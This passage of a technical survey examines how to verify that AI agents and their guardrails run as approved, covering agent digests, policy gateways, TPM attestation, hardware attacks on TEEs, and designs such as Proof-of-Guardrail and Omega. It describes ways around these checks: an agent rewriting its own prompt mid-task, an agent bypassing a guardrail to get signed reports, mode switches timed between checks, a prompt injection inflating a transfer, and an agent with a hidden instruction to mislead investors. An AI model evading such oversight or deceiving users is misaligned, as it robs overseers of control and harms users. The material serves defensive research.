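Two designs from 2026 apply similar comparisons to agents. In one, Kaptein and colleagues propose recomputing an agent's digest before each task. Every approved change, such as a new prompt or tool, would require registering the agent again, which retires the old digest. The comparison takes little computation because it runs once per task instead of at every step. However, they note that some tasks run to thousands of steps, and if an agent rewrote its own prompt on the second step, the change could go unnoticed until its next task.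 Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments.

Nguyen and Husain (2026) built and tested a comparable check in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model's identity, the code its tool uses and the digest of its system prompt with approved values. To test ATI, they simulated organisations whose agents send each other requests, and tried each attack on five models with five wordings, three times each. A panel of models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

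| Attack | Stopped before adding the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a malicious version | 81% | 100% |
| Altering the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The results without the check are more informative than the perfect scores with it. Without the check, the substitute model did the work, and nothing in its behaviour revealed the substitution. The perfect scores are less surprising because each attack changed exactly what the check compares. They show that the check works as designed, but not that it would stop an attacker who was trying to avoid it. For example, ATI identifies a tool by its module and function names, so someone who rewrote the function without renaming it would presumably pass.

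Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their simulation runs the check only once, when a request first enters, and doesn't check agents that the request reaches later. Running the check more often should add little delay, since comparing the model and tool took 0.2 microseconds. They also acknowledge that the check runs in the same process as the agent and doesn't measure binaries, containers or host machines, so it can't be relied on if an attacker controls the host. They released a software package in which the agent's host signs a report of what it is running, but a compromised host could sign a false report, and the test results don't come from that package.

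Neither design would detect a change in the gateway's mode, because both examine only the agent. The invented company's agent could be unaltered while its payments went unchecked.

### How many requests get through

The company can estimate how many requests could get through without enforcement before a change is detected and reversed. Suppose someone switches the gateway to "log only". If a checker reads the mode from memory every 10 minutes, staff need 2 minutes to restore it after an alert, and agents send 30 requests a minute, up to 360 requests could get through.

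In the worst case, the switch happens just after a check. The gateway then runs without enforcement for 10 minutes until the next check and 2 more until the repair, so at 30 requests per minute, 12 × 30 = 360 requests go ungoverned. If the switch is equally likely at any moment, the average wait for a check is 5 minutes, and an average of (5 + 2) × 30 = 210 requests go ungoverned. With a checking interval *T*, a response time *R* and a request rate *r*, the worst case is *r*(*T* + *R*) and the average is *r*(*T*/2 + *R*).

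| Time between checks | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90 | 75 |
| 10 minutes | 360 | 210 |
| 1 hour | 1,860 | 960 |
| 1 day | 43,260 | 21,660 |

Most of these requests would have been allowed anyway. If one in 50 is a payment above $500, the average of 210 requests includes about four payments that needed a person's approval. With a log-only mode like AWS's, the company can find those payments in the log afterwards, but there would be no such record if someone had turned the engine off.

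Checking more often helps a lot at first and then much less. Going from every 10 minutes to every minute cuts the average from 210 to 75, but even constant checking would only lower it to 60, because the response takes 2 minutes.

The average also assumes that the switch is timed independently of the checks. Someone who knows when the checks run could switch to "log only" just after one and back to "enforce" just before the next. Nearly 300 requests would go ungoverned in every interval, and no check would detect the change. Checking at irregular times makes this risky for the attacker. Better still, the gateway could count how often its mode has changed since it started, and the checker could read that count along with the mode.

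All of these figures depend on the checker working. The verifier in Oswal and Cadeddu's control plane checked nothing for fifty days. At this gateway's rate, a gap that long would cover 2.16 million requests. The checker should report every successful check, and staff should get an alert when those reports stop.

### Repair automatically or alert someone?

Automatic repair shortens the response time. If a tool restored "enforce" within 5 seconds of a check, the average exposure with 10-minute checks would fall from 210 requests to about 150, and the worst case from 360 to about 300. The tool would also work at 3 a.m., when a person might take far longer than 2 minutes.

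A tool that automatically restores approved settings can't distinguish sabotage from an emergency fix. Google's engineers ended the June 2025 outage by switching off a faulty check in the running system. Such a tool would have switched the check back on unless they had suspended it first. Suspending the tool is also risky, because someone might forget to resume it. If the tool immediately replaces an altered gateway, it can also destroy evidence, such as the contents of the gateway's memory and any files the intruder left there.

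Automatic repair does the most harm when the approved repository is wrong. If an engineer merged a template containing test settings, the gateway's mode in the repository could change to "log only". With automated sync on, Argo CD would copy the mistake to the cluster, normally within about three minutes, and report that the cluster and repository matched. If someone corrected the gateway's settings in the cluster, self-heal would restore the mistake in about five seconds. Argo CD also can't roll an application back while automated sync is on, so the engineer would have to correct the repository or turn off the automation. An attacker who controlled the repository, like the one who had owner-level access to LiteLLM's, could use the repair tool to distribute malicious settings.

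By default, Argo CD won't delete everything in the cluster if the repository suddenly describes no resources. One wrong word in a valid file would not trigger this safeguard.

The company can keep its record of approved values outside the repository and compare both the repository and the running gateways with it. This comparison would flag the mistaken template even though the repository and the cluster matched. Someone has to update the record after every approved change, which would be tedious for a policy set that changes daily but is practical for a setting like the mode, which should almost never change.

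With that record in place, the company could automatically reverse changes that weaken enforcement and only send alerts about other changes. If a gateway leaves "enforce" mode, the tool would save its settings and logs, restore the mode and notify someone. If the repair is a mistake, some legitimate payments will wait for approval, which is easier to put right than payments nobody approved. If a gateway becomes stricter than it should be, a person can decide what to do, since users will probably be complaining already. The tool should also notify staff of successful repairs, because a mode that keeps returning to "log only" means someone or some program is still changing it.

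## How can a remote party verify what a machine is running?

The invented company can't rely on a gateway's report about itself, since an altered gateway can repeat the approved digest and mode. A separate program can compute the digest instead, but it reads the file through the operating system, so its result can't be relied on once an intruder takes over the operating system.

The usual remedy is for each component to measure the next one before starting it, and to store the resulting digest in hardware that neither of them can rewrite. The hardware therefore holds an altered gateway's digest before the gateway runs. Many servers have a small security chip for this purpose, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

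### A record that software can only add to

A TPM keeps measurements in registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only "extend" a register, and the chip then calculates:

```
new value = H(old value || H(component))
```

H is a digest function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two values end to end. For the invented company's machine, leaving out the operating system for brevity, the register starts at zero when the power comes on and changes four times:

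```
R1 = H(0  || H(firmware))
R2 = H(R1 || H(gateway image))
R3 = H(R2 || H(configuration))
R4 = H(R3 || H(policy revision 42))
```

A toy version with two-digit numbers illustrates this. The new value is the last two digits of 7 × (old value) + (component's digest). The digests are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the gateway image, 83 for the approved configuration and 30 for revision 42. A configuration set to "log only" has the digest 19, and revision 41 has the digest 57.

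| What the machine loads | After item 1 | After item 2 | After item 3 | After item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approved items in order | 12 | 29 | 86 | 32 |
| Revision 41 in place of 42 | 12 | 29 | 86 | 59 |
| The "log only" configuration | 12 | 29 | 22 | 84 |
| The policy before the configuration | 12 | 29 | 33 | 14 |

Substituting or reordering components changes the final value. However, the toy function is easy to cheat. If an intruder loaded the "log only" configuration and the register ended at 84, they could return it to 32 by extending it once more with an invented component whose digest is 44. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the one-way digest prevents anyone from removing a measurement. An intruder would normally have to restart the machine to clear the register, and measurement would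 then begin again from the first component.

A checker can't tell from the final value alone what went wrong, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of everything it measured. The log needs no protection of its own because the checker can run the logged digests through the formula and compare the result with the register. If they match, the log is complete and in the right order.

### From a challenge to a decision

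The IETF's remote attestation architecture, RFC 9334, is the standard description of how to get these values to someone else. It has three main roles. The attester is the machine being checked, the verifier evaluates its evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. At the invented company, the attester would be the gateway's machine and the verifier would be a small service that the security team runs. The payment system would be the relying party, since it should refuse requests from a gateway that fails the check.

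1. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The machine returns this signed report with its measurement log.
4. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, normally through a certificate from the manufacturer, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. It replays the log and compares each entry with the reference values.
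6. It sends the payment system a signed result, and the payment system decides whether to accept the gateway's requests.

Without the nonce, an intruder could record a good report and replay it later. The nonce shows only that the TPM signed the report after the challenge. The measurements may be much older, and the IETF points out that the verifier can't determine their age from the nonce. This is fine for the gateway image, which the machine measured at startup. The state can also change immediately after the TPM signs the report, so the payment system needs a limit on how old a result it will accept.

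Timestamps could replace the nonce, but the attester would need a trusted clock, and many TEEs have none inside the protected area.

The verifier also has to know which machine it is examining. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines remote attestation with the encryption that protects most web traffic. The research found that a client can verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. The invented company has only a few gateways, so it could also require each one to prove that it holds a key registered to that machine. That should make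 it harder to divert the connection to someone else's server.

### Policies that arrive after the start

The chain above includes revision 42 because the machine loaded it at startup. If the policy engine fetches revision 43 at noon, the register doesn't change unless something measures the new bundle.

Linux can continue measuring after startup with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, IMA computes a file's digest when a program first opens or runs the file, adds the digest to a log and extends a TPM register, usually number 10. Someone who checks the log can find unapproved software, and also approved software that is out of date, as it would be after a rollback attack.

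IMA measures only what its rules cover. Each rule tells the kernel whether to measure files that meet some condition, according to Linux kernel documentation (2008). The Linux-IMA Wiki describes an old default set that covers programs, shared libraries and files that the administrator account opens for reading. Many companies run their gateways under an ordinary account for safety. Such a gateway could read its policy file without triggering any of those rules, so the company has to add a rule for that file. Even with that rule, IMA won't measure a bundle that the engine downloads straight into memory, because no program opens a file.

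IMA can also fail to record a rollback because, by default, it keeps a table of digests it has already recorded and doesn't record them again. Suppose a gateway starts with revision 41, moves to 42 and is then tricked into reopening 41. The log would contain only 41 followed by 42, so a verifier would reasonably conclude that 42 was in force. A kernel build option turns the table off.

Having the policy engine do the measuring is more reliable. Each time it is about to activate a bundle, it first extends a register with the bundle's digest, even if it has seen that bundle before. It could also record each mode change this way. A brief switch to "log only" between two checks would then leave two entries in the log, and no later action could remove them from the register. The verifier can rely on these entries as far as it trusts the engine's code, which the machine measured at startup.

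Some processors provide registers for this without a separate TPM. These processors support confidential virtual machines, whose memory they encrypt and isolate from the host, including the hypervisor (the program that lets a cloud provider run many customers' machines on one server). The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents at launch. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) adds four runtime registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend by the same formula. AMD's SEV-SNP measures the launch but has no equivalent runtime registers, so cloud providers often add a TPM simulated in software. The company would then also need evidence that the simulated TPM is sound.

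Intel also has an older technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects selected parts of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. In October 2026 Intel announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors would be the last to include SGX (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s, but a company designing a control plane now has little reason to choose SGX.

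### Between measuring and using

All of these methods measure a component when it loads. If an intruder later exploits a bug in the running gateway and alters its memory, the register still holds the digest of the approved image. IMA's documentation puts such attacks out of scope. A confidential virtual machine protects the gateway's memory from the host, but not from a bug in the gateway.

Files can also change between measurement and use. Measurement alone can't prevent this, but IMA logs a violation when a file is opened for writing while another program has it open for reading, or the other way round. The verifier should treat a violation on a policy file as a failure. Violations on ordinary log files are uninformative because programs read and write those files all day.

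IMA has a related feature, appraisal, which prevents a file from being opened if its signature or digest is wrong. Like fs-verity, it doesn't protect file names, so someone could give a signed test list of approvers the production list's name, and the gateway would read it. The measurement log records file names, but not which name each signed list should have, so the reference values have to pair each digest with a name.

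Another approach is to watch what software does after it loads. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) checks an AI agent's actions against limits derived from its task, but assumes the programs that collect and evaluate the evidence are intact.

### Keeping the reference values current

Every firmware update, operating system patch and gateway release changes a digest, so somebody has to update the reference values each time. If the new values are late, healthy gateways fail the check, and payments stop if the payment system enforces the result.

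The number of reference values a verifier needs depends on what it compares. Suppose that during a rollout the company's machines have two acceptable versions of the firmware, three of the operating system, two of the gateway image, one configuration and two policy revisions. These give 2 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 24 combinations, each with a different final register value. A verifier that compares only the final value needs all 24, while one that replays the log needs only the ten individual digests.

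Using separate registers also helps. The firmware project coreboot's *Measured Boot* puts data that changes between starts in its own register, so that engineers can calculate the others in advance. The company could record policy revisions in a different register from the firmware and the gateway image. According to the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, precalculated values are useful when a TPM should release a secret only in an approved state, but a good log usually matters more for remote attestation.

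For a policy set that changes every day, the release process should send each new digest to the verifier when it signs the bundle. It also needs to remove old digests from the verifier's list. If revision 41 stays on the list after the rollout, the verifier will accept a gateway that has gone back to the 5,000-dollar limit.

### Software that outsiders can check

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for the user's device. It lets outsiders do some of the checking that a company would otherwise do on its own machines.

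Apple publishes the measurements of every production version of the server software in a transparency log. Before a user's device sends a request, it obtains attestations from the servers and encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can decrypt it. The device would not send requests to a server running a version that Apple had left out of the log. Apple also publishes the software images, and in October 2024 it released tools that let researchers inspect them and run the software on a Mac. Researchers can therefore confirm that a logged measurement matches a published image and look for flaws in that image.

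Apple does not allow new software to be added to its servers after they start. The servers run only code on a signed list that nobody can extend while they are running, and administrators have no general way to log in. This suits a service whose code changes only with new releases. The invented company could freeze its gateway program in the same way, but it would still have to measure policy revisions as they arrived.

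Apple still uses Private Cloud Compute, and the system's role may grow. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on users' devices and Private Cloud Compute.

Users still have to trust Apple for the hardware. Apple designs the processors and certifies the keys that sign the attestations, so it could in principle certify a key for a machine that misreports what it is running. To make this less likely, Apple images the components of each server during manufacture and inspects the servers again when they reach the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process.

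### Who must be trusted

Remote attestation reduces the number of people whose word the company has to take, but it always leaves some. Before the payment system relies on a good result, the company has to trust:

- the maker of the processor or TPM, to have designed it properly and to certify only genuine devices
- the code that takes the first measurement, since nothing earlier measured it
- whoever supplies the reference values, which for firmware is usually the manufacturer
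- the people who run the verifier and can change its rules
- everyone who can physically reach the machine.

The IETF's architecture allows the relying party to ask the verifier for its own attestation before trusting its results. This is worth doing if the verifier runs on a shared server, but another party then has to assess the verifier.

Physical access is the item on this list that has caused the most trouble since 2025.

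### Attacks that need physical access

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks on the TEEs that Intel and AMD sell for data centres. In these attacks, someone fits a small device between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | What researchers showed | Access needed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Reading and changing memory that SGX protects; AMD's SEV-SNP is also affected | Physical access and privileged software | Under $50 |
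| WireTap (2025) | Reading secrets that SGX protects, including the keys that sign attestations | Physical access | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Stealing Intel's attestation keys and forging reports for SGX and TDX; extracting a signing key from a program under SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Taking control of virtual machines under TDX and forging their reports; a more limited effect on SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under $200 |

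The low cost of the attack equipment surprised many people. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the price at around $170,000, and that they built their own from second-hand parts with simple tools. The Hacker News (2025) gives the costs of the two preceding attacks. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes about three minutes once an attacker has the equipment.

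TEE.fail matters more for attestation than attacks that only read a customer's data, because it lets an attacker forge reports. Intel rated the machines that the researchers attacked as fully trusted and up to date. With a key from one of them, the researchers could sign a report describing any software they liked, without running it in a TEE. They also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own. If the invented company's gateway used a model on such a processor to classify requests, a valid report wouldn't prove that the model was running under protection.

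Battering RAM and WireTap work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, the current type. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller device for DDR5 that someone can install in minutes. They trace the problem to a missing guarantee of freshness. The processor can verify that the contents of memory are encrypted but not that they are current, so an attacker can roll memory back to an earlier state, just as with a policy file.

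Intel and AMD both replied that these products are not meant to resist physical attacks. In response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel cited a 2021 paper in which it had described the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. It added that an integrity feature on some newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD took the same view in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no fixes for either report. Both companies gave a similar answer about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

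Software updates may not fix these weaknesses. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the one they found, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change its memory encryption through an update. AMD sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes firmware fixes that AMD released as an extra layer of defence against another attack that needs physical access.

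I think the manufacturers' position describes their products fairly, but many customers bought those products for a different purpose. Chuang and colleagues observe that some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. In these networks, the attestation was supposed to prevent cheating by the person who has physical access to the machine.

### Attacks that need only software

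Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026 need no physical access. One of them, Fabricked, lets a malicious cloud host read and change a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attacker has to control the server's firmware, as a cloud provider does. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the attack in April, and it worked every time in their tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

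SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers even when the provider's firmware is hostile, so AMD couldn't call this vulnerability out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists some Zen 5 processors as affected and rates the severity 5.9 out of 10. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD also issued updates for the two previous generations.

Then in September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on SEV-SNP with similar results, including forged reports for a customer's virtual machine. It exploits the same part of the processor as Fabricked. Two such attacks in six months suggest that this part may have more flaws, and that a company should treat a good report as evidence that could later prove wrong.

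### Owning the hardware or renting it

The physical attacks matter less for a company that keeps its gateways in its own locked room, because an attacker would have to get into the room and, in most cases, also control the server's software. Remote attestation still exposes an intruder who came in over the network and replaced the gateway or its policies, which is the company's main reason for using it.

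Hardware that belongs to other people creates one new risk for the owner. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine Intel machine, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key and sign a report describing the company's approved gateway, however well the company locks up its own servers. The verifier should therefore accept only machines that the company has registered. The IETF's architecture already recommended narrowing trust this way, because physical possession makes many attacks possible. For six gateways, this means keeping a list of six keys and updating it when a server is replaced. Visits by repair technicians also deserve some attention, because a person could fit one of these devices quickly.

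A company that rents its servers has a harder problem, because the provider's staff can reach the machines and the provider controls the firmware. Confidential virtual machines were attractive because they were supposed to remove the need to trust the provider. The physical attacks mean that the customer still has to trust the provider's guards, locks and hiring, so Intel advises customers to understand how well the platforms they rely on are physically protected.

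There are still useful things a renter can do:

- Require a minimum firmware version in every report. AMD's processors derive a signing key from the firmware version, so a server without the fix for Fabricked should be unable to sign as one that has it.
- Ask the provider when it installed the fixes, and what it has done about Mior.
- Require evidence that the machine is in the provider's data centre. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control during attestation, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to use checks of location or lists of approved processors.

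Someone is much more likely to steal an administrator's password for the invented company's cloud account than a large cloud provider is to tamper with a server to get a 740-dollar invoice paid, so the company probably doesn't need to worry about the provider. An intruder with the password could start altered gateways, but would normally have no access to the provider's hardware or firmware and so couldn't forge a report.

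The comparison changes when an outsider, such as a regulator or customer, wants to check the company itself, because the company might then be the attacker. If it owns the hardware, it can tamper with the server undisturbed for as long as it likes. A report from a gateway in an independent provider's data centre would be more convincing to a regulator than one from the company's own locked room, because the company would need the provider's help to forge it.

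## Can a user get proof that a guardrail handled their request?

A guardrail is an enforcement point that filters a model's inputs and outputs or an agent's tool calls. If an agent's developer runs the guardrail inside a TEE, a user can get a signed report showing that this exact program handled a particular reply. The report doesn't show that the guardrail judged the reply correctly.

A company checking its own gateways has a record of what it approved, but someone chatting with a stranger's agent has neither such a record nor access to the servers, and may not know who the developer is.

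### A filter that exists only in the advertisement

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who advertises a guardrail but skips it, misconfigures it or runs an altered version. Sahara AI's project page of the same name gives the example of a fictional company, ALICE, whose finance agent promises neutral, fact-checked answers. But the fact checker is off, and a hidden prompt tells the model to encourage people to buy ALICE stock, exaggerating if necessary. When a user asks about the stock, the agent says it will return ten times their money within a year, and nothing in the chat reveals that the checker is off.

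ALICE could publish the whole agent, but developers usually treat their prompts as trade secrets. It could hire an auditor, but an agent that works across several chat platforms may have no auditor that everyone trusts. Jin and colleagues' solution is to make the guardrail public and keep the agent private:

1. The developer loads a public "wrapper" program into the TEE. It contains the guardrail and its settings, and all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through it. The TEE measures the wrapper as it loads.
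2. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent. The agent arrives after the measurement, so it stays secret and doesn't change the measured value.
3. When a request arrives, the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail.
4. The TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a digest of the request and response together. This digest is called a commitment, because nobody can later substitute a different request or response without changing it.

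Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, and ran it on Nitro Enclaves, the TEE that AWS offers cloud customers. OpenClaw could reach a model only through the wrapper. The developer had no physical access to the server, which rules out the cheap hardware attacks described in the previous section unless someone at AWS helps.

### What the user checks

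The user can make these checks offline, in this order:

1. Get the full report along with the response.
2. Check the report's signature, and check that its certificates lead back to the TEE's maker or operator, in this case AWS.
3. Compare the measurement in the report with the expected value for the public wrapper.
4. Compute the digest of the request and response, and compare it with the commitment in the report.

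A program can do all this in about 5 milliseconds, but someone has to supply the expected value in step 3. Users can compute it by building the wrapper from its source code, or use a value computed from an image the developer released. If they accept the developer's value without checking the source, they are trusting the developer they wanted to check.

Sahara AI instructs users to compare only the digest of the application code. A careful user should also compare the report's digest of the full image, because an altered operating system could interfere with an unaltered application.

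Users also need to see the full report. In the paper's sample chat, the agent adds a summary that includes "tee_verified: true", which any agent can write, even one with no guardrail. The user has to ask for the full report, which the wrapper attaches directly so that the model can't make it up.

In step 4 of the demonstration, the commitment covers only the response, a gap that Jin and colleagues disclose. Suppose the invented company's gateway worked this way and responded to an 80-dollar invoice with "Payment allowed". A dishonest operator could save that response and its report, then present both as the response to the 740-dollar invoice. The signature, measurement and digest would all be correct. The full design would expose the swap because it also commits to the request. As in ordinary remote attestation, each request should also include a fresh random number.

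### What the tests found

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering:

| Change | Which check failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| One random byte of the report | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Commitment | 100 of 100 |

Changing a file practically always changes its digest, so the results of these trials were close to certain in advance. The trials are still useful as a check on the implementation, because they confirm that the measurement covers the guardrail's code and that the verification program makes the comparisons it should. They don't test whether a developer could leave the guardrail intact and find a way around it. Even if the trials had been random samples of possible attacks, ten detections out of ten would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 26%, and 100 out of 100 with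 about 3% (at 95% confidence).

The TEE made the agent noticeably slower, mainly because of encryption and the extra programs that relay network traffic:

| Task | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the response in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
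| Writing the response in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing the signed report took about another 100 milliseconds. The percentages are rough because individual times varied widely. An extra second is probably tolerable for someone chatting with an agent, and the fact checker was already slow without a TEE.

The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. Nitro Enclaves needs the whole system to fit in memory, so the developer has to rent a larger machine. A company whose gateway already runs on a large server would see a smaller difference.

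### Why a valid proof is not proof of safety

Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety. The simplest reason is that guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.56 out of 1. It missed the other 46% of unsafe content even though it was running as advertised, and each of those failures could have come with a valid proof that the guardrail ran.

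The fact checker did better, but it missed about a fifth of false claims and wrongly rejected 39% of true ones.

A dishonest developer can also make the guardrail fail on purpose. The guardrail has to be public so that users can check it, which lets the developer test prompts against a private copy until one gets through. ALICE could turn on its fact checker, find a style of exaggeration that the checker accepts, and attach a valid proof to every misleading answer. Such a proof may be worse for users than no proof if it makes them less sceptical.

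The TEE never measures the private agent, which may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run arbitrary commands inside the TEE. In the demonstration, a small server inside the TEE requests a signed report for whatever text it receives. An agent that could run commands might send text directly to that server and get a genuine report for a response the guardrail never saw. In *ClawGuard*, a post announcing the prototype, Jin says the proof holds only if the agent cannot run such commands. That condition is hard to meet for OpenClaw, which people use because it can run tools. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only prompts, not code. This would make the proof much stronger but would exclude many useful agents.

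The proof also covers only what runs inside the TEE. In the tests, the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and the guardrail's model (Llama Guard 3) both ran on outside services. The report therefore shows that the wrapper's code sends text to a certain service and acts on the response, but not which model produced the response. The wrapper can check the service's certificate, but users still have to decide whether to trust the service.

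Few services give users proof that a guardrail handled their request. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reported in September that none of the four AI vendors it reviewed gave customers access to NVIDIA's confidential computing through their model interfaces. NVIDIA's processors have the feature, but developers who call these vendors' models can't get a report from the processors.

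### Omega: a policy engine the agent can't reach

Many of an agent's most harmful actions are tool calls, such as payments, so a user may care more about the rules for tool calls than about a text filter. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that enforces such rules inside a confidential virtual machine. Omega uses AMD's SEV-SNP to protect the virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU to protect the model.

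Omega divides the virtual machine into three privilege levels. A small monitor has the most privilege and controls access to memory. The programs that manage agents, including the policy engine, run one level below it. The agents and the model have the least privilege. An agent has no network connection of its own, so it must send a request to the level above to call a tool or contact another agent.

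Omega uses Open Policy Agent as its policy engine and translates policies from a simpler language into the one the engine uses. A policy can limit which tools an agent uses, what values it passes to them and how many times it calls them, or require the user's permission first. The agent can't read or change the policy. If a request breaks a rule, the engine returns an error. Otherwise, Omega forwards the request.

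Omega also keeps an encrypted log of each agent's actions and the engine's decisions. Every entry includes a number from a protected counter, so an operator can't restore an older copy of the log without detection. The user gets the relevant entries along with the result.

Measuring everything for every request would be slow. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega therefore stores these measurements and adds only the new ones for each request, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The final report covers the user's request, the user's policy and the result, along with the stored measurements of the model, the agent and the agent provider's own policy. It also includes a random number from the user so an old report can't be reused.

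Bodea and colleagues tested the policies by adding malicious instructions to an agent's context. In one case, the user asked for a 125-dollar transfer and the planted instruction was to add 1,000 to the amount. Each of the five kinds of attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without policies and never succeeded with them. But the team wrote a policy for each kind of attack, so the result shows mainly that the engine blocks what a rule forbids. In the transfer case, the policy required the user's permission, so its success depends on the user noticing the wrong amount.

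Blocking an attack didn't always mean the model completed its task. The best of three models made the correct tool call 99% of the time in normal use, 71% with malicious text present, and 81% with both the malicious text and the policies in place. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical request to the model.

The most important gap in this evidence is that the prototype did not have the privilege levels, so the tests did not cover the hardware barrier between the agent and the policy engine. The prototype also ran without the measured startup. The team estimated from a separate measurement that these features would add almost no delay. None of the attacks was an attempt to break into the engine.

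Omega assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly, and that a component behaves as expected once Omega has measured it. Its threat model excludes physical attacks. A formal proof of its attestation protocol also assumes that the hardware's reports are accurate. The software attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026 undermine that assumption because they let a malicious cloud provider forge reports, and Omega is meant to protect against such providers.

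Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey such systems in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. They call Omega one of the more complete designs but say it doesn't fully solve the problem of tracing results through long chains of agents. If the company's agent queries a supplier's agent, which queries a bank's, the company would need evidence about all three, and no current TEE has a built-in way to combine that evidence.

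### Attestable Audits: tying a model to its test results

A user might also want to know how well the model behind an agent performed in safety tests. A published score is little help if the developer later uses a different model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect the two with TEEs:

1. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, after checking its measurement. The developer sends the model, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. Neither can see the other's files.
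2. The TEE runs the test. It signs a report containing the digests of the model and the test, along with the score, and the report goes into a transparency log.
3. When the model later answers users, a TEE first checks that its digest matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a report that ties together the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training the model to pass that test. Proof-of-Guardrail has no equivalent protection because its guardrail has to be public.

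The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors because Nitro Enclaves couldn't use graphics processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the 12 cents on a graphics processor. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of running on ordinary processors without a TEE.

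Newer hardware removes most of this slowdown. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by under 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one by close to zero. Schnabl and colleagues also expected trouble with models too large for one graphics processor, but NVIDIA's Blackwell generation extends the protection to the links between processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

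The prototype stored the model's numbers at lower precision to fit the model into memory. The smaller version answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, while the original got 58.9%. The design lets a developer test the smaller version and serve the original, with a signed record that the smaller version came from the original. The test score then only approximates the score of the model that users get.

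An attested score can also be bad. The tested model gave toxic responses to 2.4% of the prompts in one benchmark, and the system would attach that result to every reply. Users still have to decide whether the test was relevant and the score was good enough.

The three systems differ in what they bind together:

| System | What the report identifies | What each report ties it to | What it leaves open |
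|---|---|---|---|
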